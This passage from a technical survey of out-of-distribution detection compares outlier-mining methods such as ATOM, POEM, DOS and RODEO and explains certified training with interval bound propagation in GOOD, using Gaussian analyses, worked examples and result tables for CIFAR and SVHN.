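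End-to-end accuracy counts an ID image as correct only if the detector accepts it and the classifier then labels it correctly. ATOM scores slightly lower on this measure than the ordinary network with the maximum-softmax baseline, with 91.33% versus 91.76% on CIFAR-10 and 72.72% versus 73.87% on CIFAR-100.

Both detectors reject about 5% of ID images, but they reject different ones. The baseline rejects the images on which the classifier is least confident, many of which it would have mislabelled anyway. The classifier was right about roughly half of the CIFAR-10 images that the baseline rejects, compared with about three quarters of those that ATOM rejects. ATOM's share is higher because its score measures resemblance to the outliers, not doubt about the class. ATOM can therefore reject an odd-looking frog that the classifier would have labelled correctly, and accept an ordinary-looking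 animal that the classifier mistakes for another.

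## Choosing which outliers to train on

ATOM's mining skips easy outliers because the network learns little from them, and the very hardest because some may belong to an in-distribution class. The second risk applies to CIFAR-10, which is a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. Chen and colleagues warn that the collection may still contain in-distribution images after they remove the CIFAR pictures.

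A mislabelled image can do more harm than an easy one. If the auxiliary dataset contains frogs, the network trains on some frogs labelled "frog" and others labelled "outlier", and tends to give all frogs a higher OOD score. The detector must still accept 95% of ID images, so its threshold has to rise, and an attacker then doesn't have to lower an OOD image's score as far to get it accepted. Bitterwolf and colleagues face the same problem in certified training, where they don't apply the certified loss to the hardest outliers in each batch.

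### A Gaussian model of mining

Chen and colleagues analyse outlier selection in a setting simple enough for proofs, where ID data follow a Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2I)$ in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, nearly all samples lie about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the centre $\mu$. With $\sigma=1$ and the 3072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, that distance is about 55, and few samples deviate from it by more than 2.

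The detector is a sphere with centre $u$ and radius $r$, and it accepts every input inside. OOD inputs may follow any distribution, as long as no more than a small share $\rho$ of them lies within a distance

$$\tau=\sigma\sqrt d+\sigma\gamma+\epsilon\sqrt d$$

of $\mu$. Here $\gamma$ is the margin between ID and OOD data (not ATOM's threshold, which has the same symbol). The last term allows for the attack, because changing all $d$ coordinates by $\epsilon$ moves a point by $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

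A sphere centred exactly on $\mu$ with radius $\sigma\sqrt d+\sigma\gamma$ rejects at most a share $\exp(-c\gamma^2)$ of ID inputs, for some constant $c$, and accepts at most a share $\rho$ of attacked OOD inputs. Finding $\mu$ is the hard part. The average of $n$ ID samples misses it by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, and the detector can tolerate an error of about $\sigma\gamma$, so $n$ has to be about $d/\gamma^2$.

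Good outliers reduce that number. Suppose they lie on a larger sphere around $\mu$, with radius $\sigma_o\sqrt d$, and cover it in every direction. The learner averages a few ID samples to get a rough centre $\bar x$, then searches within a distance $s$ of $\bar x$ for the point $p$ that minimises

$$L(p)=\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[\|\tilde x_i+\delta-p\|_2<t\big].$$

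$L(p)$ is the share of the $n'$ outliers $\tilde x_i$ that an attack can bring within a distance $t$ of $p$. With $t$ slightly below the radius of the outlier sphere, $L$ is zero at the true centre. If $p$ is off by more than $\sigma\gamma/4$ and there are enough outliers, an attack can bring some of those on the side $p$ has shifted towards within $t$, so $L(p)$ is positive. Minimising $L$ therefore locates the centre to within $\sigma\gamma/4$. The ID samples are needed only to find a search region that contains $\mu$. Its radius, $s=\sigma\gamma^2$, is larger than the error the detector can tolerate, and about $d/\gamma^4$ ID samples are enough to find it.

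To better reflect real auxiliary data, the full model uses a mixture. A small share $\nu$ is informative outliers on the sphere, an equal share is ID data, and the rest is easy outliers from a very wide Gaussian. The search breaks down on this mixture. The easy outliers lie far from every candidate centre, so they don't help distinguish good candidates from bad ones. The ID data lie close to $\mu$, so they count as errors against the correct centre and can make a wrong one look better.

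Mining fixes this by keeping only the outliers whose distance from the rough centre $\bar x$ is between $\sigma_o\sqrt d-s$ and $\sigma_o\sqrt d+s$. The upper limit removes most easy outliers, and the lower limit removes most ID data, which is also the intended purpose of $q$ in ATOM.

Proposition 1 states when the repaired search succeeds. The perturbation has to be small compared with the margin. The informative outliers must lie clearly outside the bulk of the ID data, but no more than a constant factor further out, and the easy outliers must spread at least about twice as far as the informative ones. Finally, there must be enough data:

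$$n\ge\frac{Cd}{\gamma^4}\log\frac1\alpha,\qquad n'\ge\frac{\exp(C\gamma^4)}{\nu^2\eta^2}\log\frac{d\sigma}{\alpha}.$$

Here $C$ is a large constant, and $\eta$ measures how evenly the informative outliers cover the sphere, with $\eta = 1$ when the covering is uniform. Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, some choice of $s$, $t$ and the two distance limits gives a detector with the same error bounds as the ideal sphere.

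Chen and colleagues illustrate the reduction in ID samples with a margin of $\gamma=d^{1/8}$. The learner needs about $d/\gamma^2=d^{3/4}$ ID samples without outliers and about $d/\gamma^4=d^{1/2}$ with mined outliers. For $d=3072$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 413 samples without outliers and 55 with them.

However, this requires a very large number of outliers. At this margin $\gamma^4=\sqrt d$, so the condition on $n'$ contains a factor of $\exp(C\sqrt d)$. Even with $C=1$, this factor is about $10^{24}$ for $d=3072$, while 80 Million Tiny Images has fewer than $10^8$ pictures. Another result avoids the exponential factor when the informative outliers cover the sphere perfectly evenly. Their average is then close to $\mu$, and about $d/(\gamma^2\nu^2)$ auxiliary images are enough. If one in ten is informative, that is about 41,000 images.

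The allowed perturbation is also tiny. In the same example, the condition limits $\epsilon$ to less than 0.25% of the standard deviation $\sigma$. For pixel values between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ can't exceed 0.5, so the limit would be at most about 0.001, compared with 0.031 in ATOM's experiments.

Proposition 1 therefore explains why a detector should mine outliers from a middle band, but it does not certify any trained neural network. It applies to spherical detectors under a Gaussian model, and the right distance limits depend on $\sigma_o$, which a learner wouldn't know in practice.

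### How hard the outliers should be

The experiments with $q$ test the same idea on images. At $q=0$ ATOM trains on the hardest quarter of each draw, and at $q=0.75$ it trains on the easiest quarter. The table gives the false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR) and the AUC that Chen and colleagues measured under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

| $q$ | SVHN FPR | SVHN AUC | CIFAR-10 FPR | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-100 FPR | CIFAR-100 AUC |
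|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.02% | 98.00% | 36.80% | 73.11% | 68.32% | 65.75% |
| 0.125 | 39.61% | 82.92% | 20.55% | 88.94% | 34.66% | 87.54% |
| 0.25 | 52.39% | 71.34% | 24.93% | 94.83% | 40.37% | 82.68% |
| 0.5 | 59.72% | 65.59% | 22.39% | 95.16% | 38.72% | 88.03% |
| 0.75 | 66.20% | 57.16% | 21.87% | 93.37% | 62.66% | 78.70% |

When the in-distribution data are house numbers (SVHN), training on the hardest outliers clearly works best, and every step towards easier outliers makes the detector worse. Chen and colleagues treat SVHN and Tiny Images as disjoint, so the top of the ranking contains hard outliers and not mislabelled digits.

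On both CIFAR datasets, $q=0$ gives the worst result under attack. Skipping the first 50,000 images lowers the false positive rate from 36.80% to 20.55% on CIFAR-10 and roughly halves it on CIFAR-100. This fits the explanation that ID images are concentrated at the top of the ranking.

Beyond $q=0.125$, the CIFAR-10 false positive rate under attack hardly changes, which is harder to reconcile with the case for hard outliers. Training on the easiest quarter gives 21.87%, far better than the 44.31% for random outliers in the earlier ablation. On CIFAR-10, much of ATOM's gain under attack may therefore come from leaving out the images most like CIFAR-10, and less from concentrating on hard outliers. Hardness matters more for clean images, where the false positive rate rises from 1.69% at $q=0.125$ to 5.35% at $q=0.75$. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between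 rows mean little.

The best setting also depends on whether it is judged by false positive rate or AUC, as did the ranking of ACET and ATOM without mining. On CIFAR-10, $q=0.125$ has the lowest false positive rate, but $q=0.5$ has the highest AUC, at 95.16% against 88.94% for $q=0.125$. At the standard threshold, $q=0.125$ is the better choice. Someone willing to reject more ID images might do better with $q=0.5$, where attacked images seem to cross the threshold by a smaller margin. The same two settings are best on CIFAR-100, but their AUCs differ by only half a percentage point.

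### Setting q without the test data

Choosing $q$ from this table would be a mistake, because in practice nobody knows which OOD inputs will arrive. Chen and colleagues instead chose it using 10,000 images from Tiny Images that they held out of training. They tried the five values in the table and picked the one with the lowest false positive rate, averaged over clean, corrupted, attacked, and both corrupted and attacked images. This gave 0 for SVHN, 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

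For CIFAR-100, the results on corrupted images determined the choice of $q$. On the held-back images, the false positive rate under corruption was 89.28% at $q=0.5$, compared with 96.22% at $q=0.125$. On the six real test sets, however, $q=0.125$ gave lower rates for both clean images (26.91% against 32.30%) and $\ell_\infty$ attacks (34.66% against 38.72%). A user concerned mainly with small perturbations therefore has reason to give them more weight in the validation average.

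Images held back from the same collection as the training outliers can help rank settings, but the error rate on them underestimates the remaining error. With $q=0.125$ on CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 5.42% of attacked validation images and 20.55% of attacked test images. The validation images resemble the training outliers more closely than test images such as house numbers or shrunken scenes do.

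### The collection of images

80 Million Tiny Images contains 79,302,017 pictures from the web, all stored at 32×32 pixels, so they fit a CIFAR network without resizing. Its creators at MIT withdrew it in 2020 because it contained derogatory labels and offensive images, so a detector that depends on it is hard to reproduce and to justify.

Chen and colleagues also tried ImageNet-RC, which they made by cropping random 32×32 patches from 1,281,167 ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels. Some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes overlap with CIFAR's, but Chen and colleagues argue that the patches will usually miss the object, so few outliers will show an ID class. With ImageNet-RC, the best value of $q$ is 0 for all three ID datasets, which supports their argument because it suggests that the top of the ranking no longer contains many mislabelled images.

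*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) found the same for NTOM, the version of ATOM without adversarial training. With ImageNet-RC as the outlier dataset, changing $q$ from 0.125 to 0 lowered NTOM's clean false positive rate from 7.21% to 4.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.06% to 19.96% on CIFAR-100. A good $q$ thus depends on both the in-distribution dataset and the outlier dataset, so anyone who changes the outliers has to choose it again.

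The next table compares the false positive rates of three methods from Chen and colleagues with each collection.

| ID dataset | Method | Clean, Tiny Images | Clean, ImageNet-RC | $\ell_\infty$, Tiny Images | $\ell_\infty$, ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 3.66% | 9.70% | 99.94% | 91.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 12.28% | 10.72% | 74.45% | 17.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69% | 4.08% | 20.55% | 7.46% |
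| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 49.21% | 18.52% | 100.00% | 96.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 50.93% | 19.79% | 76.27% | 26.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30% | 15.49% | 38.72% | 18.32% |

For ATOM on CIFAR-100, the clean false positive rate falls from 32.30% to 15.49%, and the rate under attack falls by a similar proportion. Under corruptions, the rate falls from 93.15% to 57.79%. On CIFAR-10, the change helps against attacks but raises the clean rate from 1.69% to 4.08%.

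The choice of outlier collection can matter more than the training method. On CIFAR-10, ACET trained with ImageNet-RC accepts 17.10% of attacked images, while ATOM trained with Tiny Images accepts 20.55%, even though ACET has neither mining nor an extra class. Switching both methods from Tiny Images to ImageNet-RC reduces ATOM's lead over ACET on CIFAR-10 from 54 percentage points to less than 10.

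Part of the improvement may be specific to the test sets. In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used Outlier Exposure to train CIFAR-100 detectors with two different outlier collections. With TI-300K, which contains 300,000 pictures from Tiny Images, the detector accepted 45.7% of LSUN-resize and 48.6% of iSUN. With ImageNet-RC, it accepted no images from either set. On Places365, another set of scenes, the rate fell only from 54.7% to 30.9%. ImageNet-RC probably shares some feature with LSUN-resize and iSUN, perhaps traces of how the images were shrunk, and a detector could use that feature without learning anything about the images' content.

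OpenImages, a collection of about nine million Flickr photographs under open licences, could also replace Tiny Images. Its pictures are far larger than 32×32 pixels, so the user has to shrink or crop them. Many show dogs, cats, cars or aeroplanes, and these would still be mislabelled as outliers unless the user filters them out.

### Selecting for variety

Ranking by a single score can pick the same kind of image repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by sorting TI-300K into six clusters of similar images. A selection of the images that the network scored as most in-distribution took nearly twice as many from one cluster as from another. The detector did much better when trained on outliers drawn evenly from all six clusters than on the same number from a single cluster.

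POEM uses Thompson sampling to vary which outliers it selects. Ming and colleagues add a second output to the network, an outlier logit $w^\top\phi(x)$ computed from the image's features $\phi(x)$. They keep a probability distribution over the weights $w$ instead of a single estimate, and draw a new $w$ from it at the start of each epoch. They then choose, from 400,000 candidates, the 50,000 with the smallest $|w^\top\phi(x)|$, which are the closest to the boundary under that draw. Where the data leave the boundary uncertain, different draws put it in different places, so the selected outliers cover more of the collection.

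Taking the absolute value also partly serves the same purpose as $q$. ATOM with $q=0$ favors images that the network confidently classifies as ID, such as a stray frog among the outliers. POEM ranks such images low because their logits are far from zero.

Ming and colleagues measured clean detection only, with ImageNet-RC as the auxiliary dataset. On CIFAR-100, POEM's false positive rate was 15.14%, compared with 19.96% for NTOM and 19.54% for Outlier Exposure, so NTOM's selection of hard outliers did no better than random selection. Some of POEM's advantage comes from a different loss, which uses the energy $-\log\sum_k\exp f_k(x)$ to separate ID images from outliers. With NTOM's loss, POEM's rate was 17.11%, so its selection method accounts for somewhat more than half of the improvement over NTOM.

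Adding more random outliers is a poor substitute for choosing them well. Tripling their number for an energy-based detector lowered its false positive rate on CIFAR-100 only from 19.25% to 19.19%, while training time rose from 5 to 8.9 hours. POEM took 10.3 hours to train and NTOM took 7.4.

POEM also proves that outliers near the boundary help, again for Gaussian data, but the effect in the theorem is so small that the case for POEM depends on its experiments. If each class's distance from the boundary is ten times the noise, moving the outliers from the edge of the allowed band onto the boundary improves the bound by less than 1%.

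Diverse Outlier Sampling (DOS) directly enforces variety among the outliers it selects. For each training batch, Jiang and colleagues take a small group of candidates, scale their feature vectors to equal length and sort them into clusters. They then pick the hardest outlier in each cluster and train with an extra outlier class, as NTOM does. The scaling prevents images with large feature vectors, often those on which the network is most confident, from dominating the clustering.

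They report these clean false positive rates for CIFAR-100, averaged over six test sets.

| Selection | TI-300K | ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|
| Random (Outlier Exposure) | 47.1% | 10.0% |
| Hardest first (NTOM) | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| POEM | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| DOS | 24.4% | 3.2% |

With the smaller collection, both NTOM and POEM do worse than random selection. POEM's classification accuracy also drops to 63.4%, compared with 74.4% for Outlier Exposure. DOS has the lowest average in both columns, though its lead with TI-300K comes mostly from house numbers, textures and the two sets of shrunken scenes. It accepts 59.6% of Places365 images, while Outlier Exposure accepts 54.7%.

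These figures aren't directly comparable with those in *POEM*. *POEM* reports that NTOM accepted 19.96% of OOD images, compared with 8.0% here, although the ID data, auxiliary dataset and type of network were the same. Differences in how two laboratories train or test can evidently affect the results more than the choice of selection rule. These comparisons also use unperturbed images, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain under attack.

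### Generating outliers

Selection can find useful outliers only if the collection contains them. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) tested two adversarial training methods, ALOE and a similar one, that normally use small ImageNet photographs as outliers. When they replaced the photographs with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise, a CIFAR-10 detector became markedly worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, especially under attack.

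Their theoretical example makes the reason easy to see. ID data follow a Gaussian around zero with $\sigma=1$, test outliers follow one at a distance of 4, and training outliers follow one at a distance $m$ in the same direction. The best detector for the training data puts its boundary halfway, at $m/2$. If an attacker can move any input by $\epsilon$, and ID and OOD inputs are equally common, the error rate at test time is

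$$\tfrac12\Big[1-\Phi\big(\tfrac m2-\epsilon\big)\Big]+\tfrac12\Big[1-\Phi\big(4-\tfrac m2-\epsilon\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The first half counts rejected ID inputs and the second half accepted outliers. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the error is 6.7% for $m=4$, 15.7% for $m=6$ and 34.6% for $m=8$.

Mirzaei and colleagues prove that distant training outliers increase the error, but their proof covers only training outliers at least as far out as the test outliers. In this example, training outliers that are too close also increase the error, which is again 15.7% at $m=2$ because the boundary cuts into the ID data. ATOM's results on CIFAR also suggest that closer outliers help only up to a point.

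The direction of the training outliers also matters. If they all lie on one side of the ID data, the best boundary is a flat plane, and the detector accepts any outlier on the opposite side. With almost no noise, its error is 50% in the worst case, where it accepts every ID input and every outlier. Training outliers spread over a whole sphere give a spherical boundary and a worst-case error of 0%. Proposition 1 depends on the same kind of coverage.

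RODEO is designed to produce outliers that are both near and varied. It starts from the name of an ID class and looks up words with similar meanings, such as "nail" for "screw". It drops words that are too close to the class name and adds phrases for defects, such as "broken screw". A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then alters an ID image. At each step CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, steers the result towards the new label. A final filter discards images that CLIP scores as in-distribution, and adversarial training uses the rest.

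Mirzaei and colleagues tested the result with several attacks, including 1,000 steps of PGD, and reported AUC gains of up to 50% over earlier methods. But RODEO needs class names and two large pretrained models, and its filter still has to tell hard outliers from ID images. Phrases describing defects suit factory inspection of screws better than vehicle classification, because a vehicle classifier should still recognize a broken truck as a truck.

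Cheaper methods exist. MixOE, which *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes, blends an ID image and an outlier pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde x=\lambda\,x_{\mathrm{in}}+(1-\lambda)\,x_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ brings the mixture closer to the ID image, so the user can set the difficulty directly. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that VOS instead creates outliers among the network's internal features by sampling where the features of ID classes are rare. Such outliers have no pixels, so PGD can't perturb them as it perturbs images in ATOM.

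### What the network learns from the outliers

Outliers usually come from a different dataset than the ID images, and may differ from them in sharpness, colour or framing as well as in content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that a network can learn these differences in style instead of the difference in content. It may then fail to detect an OOD object photographed in the ID style, or reject a familiar object photographed in a new style.

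Training on outliers may also reduce classification accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training and one with Outlier Exposure. Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of the same classes in an altered style. ATOM showed no loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but that test doesn't measure accuracy on altered styles. Outlier Exposure also did not improve detection of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used in training.

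Recent work has changed how the network uses outliers as well as which ones it trains on. *AOE* (2026) replaces the uniform target of Outlier Exposure with a softened version of the network's own prediction, $\mathrm{softmax}(f(x)/T)$ with a temperature $T>1$. A very high temperature makes this target nearly uniform, but with a moderate one, a van among the outliers can keep some of its probability on "truck". This should also limit the damage from an ID image mislabelled as an outlier, since the target can keep some probability on its true class. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the network's features instead of its output layer. They learn one set of typical feature directions from ID data and another from outliers. The detection score is the difference between how well the two sets reconstruct a new input's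 features.

All of these methods need outliers or a way to make them, and outside photography, getting them can be the main obstacle. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare, so a varied set of outliers is hard to collect. The detector then has only a handful of outliers to train on, which leaves few to mine from.

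## Certifying a classifier with interval bounds

Choosing better outliers makes adversarial training more effective, but it can't rule out a perturbation that the attack failed to find. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of such a failure with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They ran 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points to perturb a picture of an eight within a radius of 0.1, and the network still labelled the result an eight. An exhaustive search within the same radius found a picture that the network labelled a two.

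Exhaustive search is too slow for large networks. Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per image, and it did not finish on some images. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is faster but inexact. It computes an upper limit on the network's output that may be too high but is never too low, and it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. That is fast enough to repeat at every training step, and Bitterwolf and colleagues built their training method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), on it.

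### Passing a box through the network

IBP replaces each number in the network with an interval. At the input, pixel $i$ lies between $x_i-\epsilon$ and $x_i+\epsilon$, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. These intervals form a box that contains every image the attacker may use.

A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds biases and applies an activation function $\sigma$ such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Write $W_+$ for the weight matrix with its negative entries set to 0, and $W_-$ for the matrix with its positive entries set to 0. The limits after layer $j$, in the form that Meinke and colleagues give, are

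$$\overline x^{(j)}=\sigma\big(W_+^{(j)}\overline x^{(j-1)}+W_-^{(j)}\underline x^{(j-1)}+b^{(j)}\big),$$

$$\underline x^{(j)}=\sigma\big(W_+^{(j)}\underline x^{(j-1)}+W_-^{(j)}\overline x^{(j-1)}+b^{(j)}\big).$$

ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the correct new interval. Gowal and colleagues store each interval as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A linear layer turns these into $W\mu+b$ and $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of four.

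A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let $x=(0.6,\,0.5)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, with two hidden units

$$g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

and the logits $f_1=2g_1$ and $f_2=2g_2$. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits and equals $1/(1+e^{-|f_1-f_2|})$.

| Quantity | Value at $x$ | IBP interval |
|---|---|---|
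| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $x_1-x_2$ | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| $x_1+x_2-1$ | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| $g_1$ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| $g_2$ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| $f_1-f_2$ | 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 |

At $x$, the logits are equal, so the confidence is 0.500. IBP proves that the gap between them is at most 0.6 anywhere in the box, so the confidence is at most $1/(1+e^{-0.6})=0.646$.

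### Where the bound becomes loose

The true worst case is lower. A gap of 0.6 would require $g_1 = 0.3$ and $g_2 = 0$ at the same point. But $g_1$ reaches 0.3 only at the corner $(0.7,\,0.4)$, where $g_2$ is 0.1. For $g_2$ to be 0, $x_1+x_2$ must be at most 1, which limits $g_1$ to 0.2. The largest gap an attacker can achieve is 0.4, for instance at $(0.6,\,0.4)$, which gives a confidence of 0.599.

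The interval for each hidden unit is exact on its own. The error comes from treating the two units as independent, although both depend on the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. As the input varies over its box, the pair $(x_1-x_2,\;x_1+x_2-1)$ covers only a tilted square with half the area of the box that IBP uses. IBP's bounds must also hold for the combinations in the other half, which can't occur.

Cancellation makes this easier to see. When both units are active, $f_1-f_2=2-4x_2$, and $x_1$ has no effect because its contributions through the two units cancel. IBP adds the sizes of these contributions instead. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, derive the general rule for networks without activation functions. The exact radius of the output box and the radius from layer-by-layer propagation are

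$$\big|W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big|W^{(L)}\big|\cdots\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon.$$

The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. Without its ReLUs, the example's gap has an exact radius of 0.4 and an IBP radius of 0.8. The ReLUs reduce the IBP limit to 0.6 by cutting off the negative part of each interval.

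Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the two radii the tightness, which here is 0.5 without the ReLUs. In a newly initialised linear network, the tightness falls polynomially with layer width and exponentially with depth. If every extra layer halved it, ten extra layers would make the limit about a thousand times too wide. This explains why GOOD uses only an eight-layer network for CIFAR-10, while Chen and colleagues could train ATOM on a 100-layer DenseNet. Meinke and colleagues cite the restriction to shallow networks as a main reason for GOOD's modest accuracy.

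Training can make the bound much tighter, because a network that minimises an IBP bound also learns weights for which that bound is accurate. The bound is exact in a two-layer linear network if, for every input and output, all paths between them contribute with the same sign. In the example, the paths from $x_2$ to the gap meet this condition, but those from $x_1$ don't. The condition is a severe restriction, as Mao and colleagues show that for a product of two layers with ten inputs and ten outputs, one can choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely. A network close to meeting the condition has less freedom to fit its data, which is how they explain the low accuracy of IBP-trained classifiers.

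They also found that widening layers improves the certified accuracy of trained networks, but adding layers does not. Methods with tighter bounds than IBP usually give worse results in training because the loss becomes harder to optimise.

### From logit differences to a limit on confidence

To certify a detector that uses confidence as its score, IBP has to bound the softmax output. Bounding each logit separately and then combining the limits would give a looser bound than necessary. Suppose one hidden unit with an interval from 0 to 0.3 feeds two logits with weights 5 and 4. Bounded separately, the logits range from 0 to 1.5 and from 0 to 1.2, so the first could exceed the second by as much as 1.5. The actual difference equals the unit's value, which is at most 0.3.

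Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore combine the last layer with the subtraction, as Gowal and colleagues had done for class predictions. If $w_k$ is the row of last-layer weights for class $k$, the upper limit on $f_k-f_l$ over the ball is

$$D_{kl}(x)=(w_k-w_l)_+\,\overline x^{(L-1)}+(w_k-w_l)_-\,\underline x^{(L-1)}+b_k-b_l.$$

The confidence can be written in terms of these differences. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{f_k}$ gives

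$$\log\mathrm{Conf}(x)=\max_k\;-\log\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-(f_k(x)-f_l(x))}.$$

Replacing a difference with its upper limit makes the corresponding exponential smaller, which makes the sum smaller and its negative logarithm larger. The result is a certificate for the whole ball:

$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\log\mathrm{Conf}(x')\;\le\;\max_k\;-\log\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-D_{kl}(x)}.$$

In the two-class example, $D_{11}=0$ and $D_{12}=0.6$, which gives 0.646 again. Ten classes require 100 differences, ten of which are zero. This step can also add some slack when there are more than two classes, because the formula combines the worst cases for all the differences, but the perturbation that most separates frog from truck may not be the one that most separates frog from ship.

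### A loss that training can reduce

Bitterwolf and colleagues use this certificate to evaluate finished networks but not to train them, because the differences $D_{kl}$ are very large early in training. The term for $l=k$ always contributes 1 to the sum. If the other differences are 100, the remaining terms are around $10^{-44}$, so the limit on the confidence is almost exactly 1. Small changes to the weights have no measurable effect on this limit, so its gradient is too close to zero to train with.

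They get around this with a looser limit. A sum of $K$ terms is at least $K$ times its smallest term, and therefore

$$\max_k\;-\log\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-D_{kl}(x)}\;\le\;\max_{k,l}D_{kl}(x)-\log K.$$

Minimising the right-hand side means reducing the largest difference, which has a usable gradient at any size. Both limits are smallest when all logits are equal throughout the ball.

The looser limit is a poor certificate, though it still works as a training signal. In the example it allows a confidence of $e^{0.6}/2=0.911$, compared with 0.646 for the tighter limit. Bitterwolf and colleagues say the two are often quite close, but this can hold only when the differences are small. With ten classes and all differences between distinct classes equal to 0.5, the tighter limit is 0.155 and the looser one is 0.165. When the differences are all 3, the limits are 0.69 and 2.0, and the looser one is meaningless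 because confidence cannot exceed 1.

Even this quantity can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, which is about 2.3 for a ten-class network that guesses uniformly. Added directly, it would dominate the training. The loss in GOOD, the confidence upper bound loss, therefore takes a logarithm. With $A=\max_{k,l}D_{kl}(x)$,

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CUB}}(x;\epsilon)=\log\Big(\frac{A^2}{2}+1\Big).$$

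The loss is 13.1 for $A=1000$ and 3.9 for $A=10$. When $A$ is large, reducing it by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.02 regardless of the value of $A$, so an outlier with a huge limit can't dominate training. When $A$ is small, the loss is close to $A^2/2$, so training can keep reducing limits that are already low.

The full objective adds this to the ordinary classification loss, with a weight $\kappa$ that plays the same role as $\lambda$ in Outlier Exposure:

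$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\big[\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CUB}}(z;\epsilon)\big].$$

Interval bounds remove the need for the inner search for a perturbation, which took most of the time in ACET and ATOM. But the logarithm isn't enough to make the training stable. If the certified loss starts at full strength, the network learns to give every input a uniform prediction, which minimizes the second term, and it never recovers.

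Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid this collapse by starting with a small radius $\epsilon$. The boxes widen as $\epsilon$ grows, so a small radius gives limits that the network can meet while still classifying images. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, training begins from a network already trained with CEDA, the version of ACET without an inner attack. The radius then rises linearly to its final value at epoch 204, and $\kappa$ rises to 1 at epoch 298 of 900. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the first two epochs use only ID images, $\kappa$ rises to 0.3 over the next hundred, and $\epsilon$ reaches its maximum of 0.3 at epoch 130 of 420.

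### Certifying only the easier outliers

The certified loss penalises the network when the upper bound on its confidence for an outlier is high, even if that outlier shows an ID class. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on 50 million images from 80 Million Tiny Images after removing the CIFAR pictures, but still found objects from CIFAR-10 classes among them. Training on a truck labelled as an outlier lowers the network's confidence on CIFAR-10 trucks too, as mislabelled frogs would in ATOM.

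Quantile-GOOD limits the damage by requiring a guarantee only where one is feasible. It computes the worst-case loss $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CUB}}(z;\epsilon)$ for each of the 128 outliers in a batch and applies it only to the fraction $q$ with the lowest values. The rest receive the clean loss $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CUB}}(z;0)$, which penalizes high confidence on the unperturbed image only. The number in a model's name is $q$ as a percentage. GOOD80, for example, applies the worst-case loss to 102 outliers in a batch and the clean loss to the other 26. GOOD100 applies the worst-case loss to all of them, and GOOD0 to none, which makes it a variant of Outlier Exposure.

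ATOM and Quantile-GOOD both sort outliers by difficulty, but they use the order differently. ATOM drops the easy outliers because the network learns little from them. Easy outliers are still useful in Quantile-GOOD, since low confidence at one point doesn't imply a low upper bound on confidence over the surrounding box. Quantile-GOOD also keeps the hardest outliers in training, so a truck mislabelled as an outlier still pushes confidence down, though less strongly than under the worst-case loss.

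GOOD0 shows how much the guarantee depends on the training. On CIFAR-10 it gives unperturbed CIFAR-100 images a mean confidence of 18.9%, but the mean certified upper limit on confidence around those images is 100.0%. GOOD0's GAUC is 0 on every OOD dataset tested.

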